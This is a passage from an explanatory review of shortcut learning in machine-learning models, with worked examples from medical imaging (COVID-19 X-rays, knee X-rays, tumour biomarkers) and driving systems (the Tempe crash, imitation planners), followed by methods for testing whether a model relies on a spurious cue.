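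DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way these developers did. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays from an online repository, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 from the NIH. Their second had 1,596 images from patients with COVID-19 and 96,270 from PadChest, the collection mentioned earlier. It was meant to be better because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and one research team had published both parts.

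DeGrave and colleagues then took the networks trained on each dataset and tested them on the other. The AUROC fell from 0.992 on new images from the training sources to 0.76 in one direction, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. The networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

The Spanish dataset was no less prone to shortcuts than the first, although its images came from one region. Its PadChest images came from a single hospital and were taken earlier than its COVID-19 images, which came from several hospitals. The X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the COVID-19 images, compared with 4.7% of the PadChest images.

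DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the fall. Simpler networks did no better, so model size did not explain it. Images from scientific papers probably show more obvious disease than images of everyone who tested positive, which could make the second dataset harder for any classifier. But the gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

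The researchers looked for the cues with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted image edges, corners, the diaphragm or the text on the film. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. This network changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as a real infection would, but it also added or removed text markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably changed their answers for the redrawn images, so they may have learned something about the disease as well as the shortcuts.

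One suspected cue was the position of the patient's shoulders, which usually appeared at the upper edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders in one negative image up to the top corners, the log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −11.24 to −4.77, which is a change in probability from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. The classifier would still have labelled the image negative, but a medically meaningless edit had raised the predicted probability several hundredfold. As a control, the researchers moved 1,000 randomly chosen patches to the same corners, and hardly any had as large an effect.

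These networks were reconstructions based on published directions. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that researchers usually publish directions for making a model, not the trained model, and that the same directions can produce many different models. He and his colleagues therefore built and audited hundreds of variants. Their results are strong evidence against the published methods, but they do not establish which shortcuts any particular published model had learned. Janizek adds in the same article that network design had a limited effect, while better data had a very sizable one.

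A test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If infected patients at both hospitals are more often men, or more often too ill to stand for the usual view, a classifier can rely on these cues and still pass the test. Such cues may explain some of the remaining performance of 0.70 or 0.76. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

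### Marks that people add to images

The left–right markers on X-rays vary in style between hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues tested how much these markers affected a network that detects COVID-19 by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a 99% probability of COVID-19. The negative image's log-odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely changed the output as much.

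Swapping the left–right markers gave direct evidence that the classifier relied on them, although the figures describe one pair of images, not the average effect over the test set. The evidence about arrows is less direct. Images in scientific papers often have arrows pointing to the disease, and in the first dataset only the source of the positive images contained them. Saliency maps highlighted the arrows, but the experiment did not swap them.

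The skin classifier mentioned earlier had a closely related problem because it relied on doctors' ink markings. A ruler could have the same effect if doctors mainly measure the lesions that worry them. A classifier that relies on such cues may raise a false alarm when a doctor outlines a harmless mole before removing it, and it may miss a melanoma in a photograph that a patient took at home. Researchers can test for this more cleanly than for most other shortcuts because they can photograph the same lesion with and without the ink or the ruler.

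Treatment also leaves visible signs in images, such as the chest drain in an X-ray of a collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues warn that such cues may exist in every hospital. For instance, hospitals everywhere use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to move, so a pneumonia model that scores portable images higher might also do well at new hospitals. But its score would add little for a doctor who ordered a portable X-ray because the patient was so ill. Zech and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test for it.

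### Predicting diet from a knee X-ray

The tasks in the cases so far were reasonable, so a good score could have come from detecting the disease. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, removed that ambiguity by choosing tasks with no plausible medical basis. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how they used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, to train networks to predict whether patients avoided drinking beer or eating refried beans.

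The networks were more accurate than they should have been. Dartmouth Health calls their accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports moderate accuracy for refried beans, along with spurious saliency maps. Such maps can mislead, because a map always highlights some part of the knee, and a reader who trusts the prediction may mistake that part for a discovery.

The researchers attribute the result to confounders such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic. Patients at one clinic may eat differently from those at another, so a network that recognises the clinic can use it to predict diet. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers had only slight success in removing such cues, because the networks then learned others. Brandon Hill, a co-author, calls the problem "pernicious" for this reason.

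Eating beans leaves no trace in a knee, so the networks must have used an indirect cue. It is harder to establish which one. Part of their accuracy may have come from the patient's body rather than the X-ray machine, because a knee X-ray also reflects age, sex and build, all of which can be related to diet. Such an association might hold in other clinics, but it would not mean that the knee shows what a person eats.

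A beer detector has no clinical use, but the study matters to researchers who train a network to predict something that no doctor can see in an image and then claim that the image contains it. Hill argues that the burden of proof "just goes way up" for such claims. The same training procedure would have given an encouraging score for a medically plausible trait, and few readers would have questioned it.

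### Biomarkers that occur together

Shortcuts are hardest to judge when the cue is part of the disease. Some cancer treatments depend on biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, which laboratories normally find with molecular tests. Researchers have trained networks to predict biomarkers from ordinary microscope slides of the tumour, which would be faster and cheaper. But biomarkers often occur together, so a network can predict one by recognising the effects of another.

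Muhammad Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick examined models that predict biomarkers from tumour slides in a study published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. They analysed slides from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Several models had high overall accuracy, but accuracy often fell substantially when the researchers grouped patients by a related factor and measured it within each group. These factors were linked biomarkers, the tumour's grade (how abnormal its cells look) and its total number of mutations.

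Their main example is BRAF, a gene that is mutated in some colorectal cancers. BRAF mutations often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which the cell fails to repair certain errors in its DNA. An invented example illustrates what stratification does. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that the BRAF mutation is present in 100 of these and in 40 of the other 800. A model that detects MSI perfectly and knows nothing about BRAF gives these results:

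| | BRAF mutated | BRAF normal | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With MSI | 100 | 100 | "mutated" for all 200 |
| Without MSI | 40 | 760 | "normal" for all 800 |

The model detects 100 of the 140 mutations, a sensitivity of 71%, and correctly classifies 760 of the 860 tumours without the mutation, a specificity of 88%. Its AUROC is 0.80. Within each row, its prediction is the same for every tumour, so its AUROC there is 0.5. The real models' AUROCs generally did not fall that far, since some of the models probably detected part of the biomarker's own effect.

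The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the study's explanation that BRAF mutations and MSI are treated differently, so a model that confuses them would misguide the choice of drug even if its overall AUROC were high. The patients at risk are those with only one of the two, which includes the 100 tumours with MSI but normal BRAF and the 40 with a BRAF mutation but no MSI.

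The researchers also tested how much the networks added to what doctors already know from the tumour grade, which pathologists routinely assign by looking at the slide. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that in some tasks the networks reached just over 80% accuracy, while the grade alone gave about 75%. The networks therefore look far more useful when compared with guessing than when compared with the grade.

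Reliance in this study is inferred from patterns of accuracy, because nobody can edit the MSI out of a slide the way DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between X-rays. This inference is good when a score collapses within strata, but smaller drops could have other causes. A mutation may change the tissue more visibly in some tumour types than in others, and accuracy estimates from small strata are unreliable.

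These associations also differ from a scanner's mark because they arise from the biology of the tumours. They may well hold in the next hospital, in which case external validation would not reveal that the model relies on them. Whether a model may use them depends on its task, as with the patient's age in the earlier example. A model that mostly recognises MSI could still help decide which tumours the molecular laboratory should test first, and the Warwick researchers accept such uses. They reject using current models in place of the molecular test, where a doctor would choose a drug based on a mutation that the model had only inferred from features that usually occur with it.

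## Shortcuts in driving perception, and failures that resemble them

Street scenes allow cleaner experiments on shortcuts than tumour slides do, because researchers can erase a car from a photograph and check whether a network still finds the pavement. Failures on real roads are harder to explain, because a vehicle can miss or misread a pedestrian for several reasons besides a shortcut.

### Four causes of a missed or misread object

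Suppose a car approaches a person in the road and doesn't slow down. The detector may have relied on context, such as a zebra crossing, that is missing here. The person may belong to a type that the training images did not include, such as someone in a bulky carnival costume. Low sun or a dirty lens may have spoiled the camera image. Or the detector may have found the person in time, and the tracker or planner made the mistake. Different evidence would identify each cause:

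| Cause | What to examine | Result that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on context | The same person in different surroundings | The detector finds the person only in the usual surroundings |
| Type absent from training | The training images, and the same type of person in many settings | No examples in training, and misses in every setting |
| Degraded sensor | The recorded image next to a clear one of the same scene | The person is faint in the recorded image, and the detector finds them in the clear one |
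| Tracking or planning error | The logged output of every stage | Timely and correct detections, followed by a wrong predicted or planned path |

Some types of pedestrian may also appear only rarely in the training data, which is one reason to measure detection separately for children and darker-skinned pedestrians.

The causes can also combine. The detector in the earlier example gives context a weight of 1 and a person's outline a weight of 3, so in clear weather context never changes the answer. If fog reduces the outline's contribution to less than 1, context determines the answer. The detector would therefore pass a test for reliance on context in clear weather and fail the same test in fog.

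### Erasing the surroundings

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased single objects from photographs. They cut out each object along its labelled outline, used an image-editing network to fill the hole with plausible background, and measured how other networks responded to the edited photographs.

Their first test used a classifier that lists which of 80 types of object a photograph contains. For keyboards, for example, they compared a photograph with the keyboard erased to versions with the keyboard left in and some other object erased. A classifier that recognises keyboards by their appearance should give every version with a keyboard the higher "keyboard" score. Across all types, the classifier broke this rule in 34% of cases. One photograph of a desk scored 4.67 for "keyboard" with the keyboard erased, and 1.99 with the keyboard present but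 the monitors erased. For computer mice, the classifier broke the rule in more than 90% of cases, despite a good average precision (a summary of precision and recall) of 0.88 on ordinary photographs.

The second test was closer to driving and used a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road or pavement. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the output and the correct answer overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Erasing a car noticeably changed the IoU of the road in 21% of cases and of the pavement in 22%. These figures include both increases and decreases, so some of the changes may have been improvements. Traces of the editing probably don't explain the changes, because erasing most other objects had little effect.

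Results on unedited photographs were similar. The network's IoU for pavements was 0.67 in 258 photographs with cars and 0.40 in 149 without. This comparison is weaker because places without cars differ from busy streets in other ways, and their pavements may be harder to outline. When Shetty and colleagues retrained the network on images with objects erased, its IoU without cars rose only to 0.46. Either the retraining left much of the network's reliance on cars in place, or much of the gap had another cause.

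These photographs came from general collections, not from cameras on cars. The results show that networks can learn to use cars to tell road from pavement, but not how common this is in driving systems.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, expect similar problems in driving data. Pedestrians often appear with pushchairs, and traffic lights with crossings, so a network may use one to recognise the other. They call this co-occurrence bias. They argue for it from a causal diagram of a driving system, and their main experiments do not measure how well the system detects pedestrians without pushchairs. When they added a module designed to counter the bias, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.44% to 0.26%. This fits their explanation, but the module could have helped for other reasons.

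### Causal confusion in planners that imitate drivers

A planner trained on recordings of human driving can learn a shortcut that fails even on the roads where the recordings were made. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, the light stays on until the driver releases the pedal, and the correct action in those frames is "brake". A network can therefore predict the driver's braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian.

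Such a rule can score very well. Suppose the camera records ten frames a second and the driver brakes once in a minute, for three seconds. If the light lags the pedal by one frame, the rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. It is right in 598 of 600 frames, an accuracy of 99.7%. New recordings would not expose the problem, because a human still operates the brake in them.

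On the road, the network controls the brake, so the dashboard brake light comes on only after the network brakes. Because the network waits for the light before braking, it never brakes. One of its two errors on the recording was at the frame where braking had to begin. A network trained on images without the dashboard would have had to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and would drive better despite having less information.

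What the driver saw and did a moment earlier is the confounder here, because it affects both the current image and the current action. It makes the light correlated with braking, much as the hospital made the scanner's mark correlated with the diagnosis. For a pneumonia classifier, the correlation usually holds until the classifier is used at another hospital, but for a planner it no longer holds once the planner takes control.

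de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in computer games and simple control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input, in some games as a small number on the screen. In Pong, networks that could see the number had a lower loss on held-out recordings than networks that could not, but they earned fewer points when they played.

For driving, they cite another group's experiment in the simulated streets of *Grand Theft Auto V*. A planner that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When the planners drove, the one with past positions averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38) and more interventions (2.94 against 1.30). The collision figures varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55), so they are weak evidence on their own. The overall results are consistent with causal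 confusion, but they don't show which part of the history the planner relied on.

Tang and colleagues tested reliance on the car's own speed more directly. They gave a planner called VAD-tiny a false speed of zero, and the average distance between its planned path and the recorded one rose from 0.74 metres to 6.94 metres. They interpret this as evidence of a shortcut, but any competent planner must use the car's speed and should plan a different path when given a speed of zero. A more convincing test would measure whether the planner still reacts to a car cutting in when its speed reading is correct.

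### Auditing a planner object by object

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to look for shortcuts in a finished planner without retraining it. All of them work at a research institute of the carmaker Geely. They audited SparseDrive, a public planner that takes in six camera images and keeps an internal record of each object it detects. They measured each object's influence by blanking its record alone, rerunning the planning stage and calculating how much the planned path changed.

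A separate calculation estimates whether the object could physically matter:

plausibility = detection confidence × the larger of (overlap with the car's path, urgency) × weight for the object's type

Urgency rises as the time to a possible collision falls, and it is zero for a parked object beside the road. The audit looks for objects with high influence and low plausibility, and never flags one with a plausibility of 0.6 or more.

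Guo and colleagues first tested the audit on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner that they had programmed to brake for letterboxes and billboards. The audit found 89% of these planted shortcuts, and 95% of the objects it flagged were planted shortcuts. When objects were flagged by influence alone, only 34% were planted shortcuts, because a good planner also reacts strongly to the car in front. The planted shortcuts suited the method because they were separate objects, mostly beside the road. The audit only checks detected objects, so it would miss a planner that slowed down because of the colour of the road surface.

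They then audited SparseDrive on 81 frames, containing 4,016 objects, from nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Blanking a physically relevant object changed the path by an average of 0.046 on their relative scale, about 9.5 times as much as blanking an irrelevant one (0.005).

Guo and colleagues also report that the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant object. They take this as evidence of occasionally severe reliance on shortcuts, but they are comparing a maximum with an average. Their counts work out to about 40 irrelevant objects and fewer than one relevant object per frame, and the largest of 40 values will usually be far above their average even if the differences are mostly noise.

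Low plausibility also doesn't prove that an object is irrelevant. A car braking in the next lane may be the first sign of a pedestrian hidden behind it, and a careful driver would respond to the braking. The audit is useful for finding objects that deserve a closer look. When the researchers blanked the flagged objects, the path's average error rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They conclude that this error is a poor measure of reliance on shortcuts, but the flagged objects may also have carried some useful information.

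### Language shortcuts

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in video and text and answer in words. Their developers hope that a model will base its action on the right cause if it explains the scene first. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested this on five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

Each model had two versions, both trained on videos filmed from cars, many of which showed accidents. Both versions had to identify whether there was an accident, describe the scene and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. Before choosing, one version also had to write a counterfactual, which explained how the accident would not have happened without its cause.

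The counterfactual step made the models more cautious. In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on videos where the right answer was "stop", but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% where the right answer was "keep going". On videos without accidents, versions of this model with the counterfactual step chose to stop or slow down 61% to 69% of the time, depending on their training, compared with 12% to 25% for versions without it.

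To test whether the models were reacting to the cause of the accident, Oh and Lee masked parts of the video before the collision. People changed their decisions most often when the mask hid the object that caused the accident. Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the counterfactual step changed its decision in 52.4% of cases when the mask hid the cause, 54.6% when it hid irrelevant objects and 51.9% when it hid background. The other models were mostly just as unselective, with or without the step. Such high rates for every mask may partly reflect unstable answers, but they make it unlikely that the model had identified the cause.

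Oh and Lee call the counterfactual step a linguistic shortcut. Their evidence for a general bias towards caution is good, but they did not find the cue behind it. To test whether words about hazards trigger braking, they added either hazard-related or neutral text to normal videos. In the most basic version with the counterfactual step, false decisions to stop or slow down rose from 69% to 72% with the hazard text and to 79% with the neutral text, so hazard words alone cannot explain the bias.

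The same bias might explain some of the better driving scores that earlier studies attributed to counterfactual reasoning. On nuScenes drives in which the human driver moved at least 0.3 metres sideways, a model trained without such reasoning planned a sideways movement that large in 17.9% of cases, while a model trained with it did so in 6.0%. Most recorded drives are nearly straight, so a planner that rarely turns can have a low average error. Large commercial models may behave differently from the small ones in this study.

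### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crossing at that point. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used vehicle data obtained from Uber to reconstruct what the software had done.

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and roughly 100 metres away. Braking within the software's own limits would have stopped the car in about 40 metres. The system first classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a cyclist. It tracked her until the impact but never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path.

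According to the NTSB, the changes of category mattered because the software discarded an object's previous positions each time the category changed. It used those positions, along with a typical goal for the category, to predict the object's path. Without them, it could assign a newly classified cyclist in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane, even if the earlier positions showed movement across it. The software treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

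The software also gave pedestrians no explicit goal when they were away from a crossing. It could still predict that such a person would cross the road if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and could observe their movement. The well-known rule about goals probably didn't decide the outcome, because the categories the NTSB lists for Herzberg do not include "pedestrian".

Other safeguards failed as well. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected that a collision was imminent, but its designers had ruled out emergency braking when it could no longer prevent a crash. Uber had deactivated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone.

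The evidence for a tracking and planning error is strong because the NTSB identified the rule that discarded the pedestrian's previous positions. A degraded sensor is less likely to have been the main cause, since the system detected her early and reported no sensor failure. Neither finding explains why the classification was wrong and kept changing. The classifier may have relied on context, associating traffic lanes with vehicles, or it may have been trained on too few examples of people pushing bicycles. The software combined lidar, radar and camera data, and disagreement between them could also have contributed.

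A shortcut was therefore possible, but the investigation did not show one. The assumption about crossings resembles a shortcut because it relies on a cue that fails when people cross elsewhere. However, it was an explicit rule in the path prediction, so changing the classifier's training would not have removed it. Engineers with the original software could have distinguished the rule's effect from that of a classifier shortcut by replaying the sensor data with a crossing added to the map, and then replaying a recording of a person without a bicycle in the same place.

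Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). By then Uber had changed several parts of the system, including the rule that discarded previous positions, so we can't tell from the improvement what was wrong with the original classifier.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

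In March 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, opened an engineering analysis of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. NHTSA followed with an information request in July.

Crashes in glare, fog and dust first suggest degraded sensing, because all three reduce the contrast in a camera image. A shortcut is also possible, though the crashes alone do not establish one. If a detector relies on lane markings or the shape of the road to find other vehicles, it can miss a nearby vehicle that is still visible when fog hides those cues. The training data may also have contained too few dusty roads. If the system did not detect that its images had become unreliable, or detected it and did not slow down, the decisive fault would lie outside the classifier.

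The camera recordings could narrow this down. If people cannot see the other vehicle in the frames that the network received, the frames lacked the information any classifier would need to find it reliably. If people can see it easily, investigators could make two altered versions of clear images, one with artificial fog over only the vehicle and one with fog over everything else. If the detector misses the vehicle when fog covers only the surroundings, it is relying on context.

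### Why public crash records seldom settle the cause

To show that the background caused a detector to miss an object, investigators need to know what the detector would have done with the same object against a different background. A crash provides evidence from only one place, in one kind of light. Testing other conditions requires the original sensor data and the exact version of the software, which manufacturers rarely publish. A police report or short video clip usually contains neither, and even the detailed account of the Tempe crash describes the classifier's outputs but includes no test of what produced them.

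Collections of crashes have a different weakness, because they leave out drives that ended safely. To calculate a crash rate from nine crashes in poor visibility, researchers would need to know how far the cars drove in those conditions with the system on. Identifying a shortcut requires more specific data. If most of the pedestrians a system hit were away from crossings, the system may rely on crossings to detect people, or it may drive faster between crossings and have less time to stop. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare its encounters with pedestrians at and away from crossings at similar speeds, including encounters that ended safely.

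## Tests that show whether a model relies on a shortcut

Unlike most crash investigators, a model's developers have the data and software to test for a suspected shortcut, and they can do so before release. But most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of 173 papers by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues.

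Developers who suspect a cue can check whether it predicts the label in the data, whether it can be recovered from the model's internal activations, and whether the model's output depends on it. Only the third check establishes that the model relies on the cue, but the first two are easier and help developers choose which cues to test.

### Whether the cue predicts the label

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe G-AUDIT, a method that screens a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, G-AUDIT computes a utility and a detectability. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

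utility = H(label) − H(label, given the attribute)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the earlier worked example, half of the images show disease, so the uncertainty about the label is one bit. The scanner mark agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of images, and knowing it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so its utility is 0.53. The lesion agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of images and has a utility of 0.28.

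Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The researchers train a network to do this, then use the same kind of calculation to compare its predictions with the recorded values on images it did not train on. Where the disease affects the image, they train a separate network for each diagnosis, because a single network might infer the patient's age from the disease.

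Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with "malignant" or "benign" as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
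| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three top-ranked attributes. Networks could recover the images' original height even after the researchers had resized them all to the same dimensions. That height may be a proxy for the camera or the clinic. The utilities are small. A utility of 0.05 for a yes-or-no mark in a balanced dataset would mean that the mark agrees with the diagnosis in about 63% of images.

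A real sign of disease also has high utility and detectability, so a medical expert has to decide which attributes are suspicious. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes a forerunner of G-AUDIT, reports that the earlier method reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts that the researchers had inserted into images. But G-AUDIT can assess only recorded attributes. Finding unrecorded ones requires other methods, such as slice discovery, which searches for groups of cases with unusually many errors.

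X-ray contrast and sharpness differ between hospitals but rarely appear in patient records. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect such differences. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR into two halves and altered the contrast of one half. Because the split was random and none of the images showed disease, a network that learned to tell the halves apart must have used contrast. They trained other networks on sharpness in the same way.

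The researchers then tested each network twice on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months. Contrast and sharpness should be unrelated to infection in these images, so the AUROC in the first test should be close to 0.5. It was between 0.47 and 0.56. For the second test, they altered the contrast or sharpness of all the positive images, and the AUROC rose to 1.00, as expected. They call networks that pass both tests "certified detectives".

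On COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the sharpness detective separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast detective with 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the detectives scored between 0.45 and 0.56. The COVIDx scores are good evidence that contrast and sharpness predict the label in that collection, but a model trained on it might still rely on something else. The low scores on the other collections rule out only these two cues.

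### Whether the model encodes the cue

The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, often about a thousand, called an embedding. The last layer calculates the output from this list. To probe a disease classifier, researchers keep the earlier layers fixed and train a new last layer to predict the suspected cue instead of the disease. If the new layer does better than chance, the embedding encodes the cue.

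In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) probed networks they had trained to detect fluid around the lungs. The probes estimated patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to estimate age. The disease networks had therefore encoded some information about age without being trained to. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for several types of medical image encode age, race and sex.

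Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, combine more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts in embeddings into an open-source package. They tested 12 of them on artificial embeddings with planted cues of known strength. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none, so the researchers recommend counting how many methods agree. Requiring agreement from at least 7 of the 12 eliminated false alarms. Because three methods always reported a shortcut, this rule in effect required agreement from only four of the other nine. It would miss a weak cue, since only five methods reported a shortcut when the weakest cue was planted.

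ShortKit-ML applied 13 methods to embeddings of CheXpert X-rays, and 6 to 8 of them flagged the patient's sex. Without the three unreliable methods, 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 did. ShortKit-ML checks whether an embedding still contains information about an attribute after accounting for the diagnosis. Many of its methods therefore measure whether the embedding encodes the attribute, and a positive result does not establish that the classifier uses that attribute.

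Race has caused particular concern because radiologists generally believed nobody could recognise it in an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. In external validation, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers could not find out how the networks did this. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and models that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. The result may not hold for every type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well to another institution. Its experiments suggest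 that the networks inferred race from confounders.

### Why encoding does not prove use

Gichoya and colleagues also found that probes could recover race from disease classifiers, and warned that such classifiers might use it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) reply in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a successful probe cannot show that a classifier uses race.

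A simple version of their argument uses an embedding of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Suppose the classifier computes its disease score as x₁ + x₂, while the difference x₁ − x₂ reveals the patient's sex. A probe can learn to subtract the numbers and identify the sex perfectly, but changing the difference while keeping the sum fixed does not change the disease score. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, because a classifier must encode any cue it uses but may also encode cues it doesn't use.

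Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use in the same models. They ran six pretrained networks on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted the part of the embedding that a linear formula could predict from the attribute. They then retrained the last layer and measured how far the average AUROC for ten findings, such as pneumonia, fell:

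| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Fall in AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex most strongly but relied on it very little. The strength of the association between attribute and finding in the data explained about half of the variation in these falls in performance, and predicted them much better than the strength of encoding did. A developer with time to test only a few cues might therefore do better to choose them with a dataset audit than with a probe.

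The drops in performance may understate how much the original classifiers used each attribute, because the retrained last layer could compensate with related features. The subtraction also removed only linear information, and a small nonlinear network could still recover sex from the edited embeddings with an AUROC of 0.97. Heart failure is also not clearly a shortcut, since it can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to collect around the lungs.

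### Masking, inserting and redrawing the cue

Researchers can measure reliance more directly by changing the cue in the image and comparing the model's outputs. The simplest way is to cover the cue. Covering any part of an image makes it look unusual, which could itself change the output, so they also cover random patches of the same size as a control. If the output changes much more when they cover the cue than when they cover a random patch, the model probably relies on the cue.

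An unchanged output after masking is harder to interpret. Gichoya and colleagues divided chest X-rays into nine parts and found that removing any one of them hardly affected how well a model recognized race. Yet in most cases a single part alone worked almost as well as the whole image. When a cue is spread across the image, a mask large enough to remove it would also hide the disease.

Researchers can also insert a cue into images that lack it. In the worked example, adding the scanner mark to an image without a lesion would raise the ideal learner's log-odds of disease from −3.59 to 0.81, or from a probability of about 3% to 69%. Adding the mark to both diseased and healthy images also shows whether it can override a visible lesion.

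Drenkow and colleagues use insertion to estimate how much harm a cue could do. They add an artificial mark to the skin images so that it agrees with the diagnosis at a chosen rate, then train a classifier on them. They test the classifier once with the mark still agreeing at that rate and once with the mark always indicating the wrong diagnosis. For marks with the same utility as the year, height and width in the table, the AUROC was about 0.2 lower in the second test. This is close to a worst case, because the network can detect the mark perfectly and few hospitals would have images with a completely reversed association. The experiment shows that the training procedure can produce a classifier that relies on such a cue, but a particular finished classifier may not use image height at all.

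Researchers cannot cover or paste in an attribute such as age. They can instead train a generative network to redraw an image with the attribute changed and everything else the same, and give both versions to the classifier. (DeGrave and colleagues did the reverse when they redrew COVID-19 X-rays to change the diagnosis and then looked for altered cues.)

Redrawn images are good evidence only if the generator changes nothing except the attribute being tested. Zhang and colleagues ran their contrast detective on a mixture of real X-rays and X-rays from RoentGen, a generator whose images look convincing. The AUROC was 0.05, which means the detective separated the two kinds almost perfectly but ranked them in reverse. A classifier might likewise react to the contrast of a redrawn image rather than to the changed attribute. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing two redrawn images,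 only one of which has the attribute changed.

### Shortcut testing

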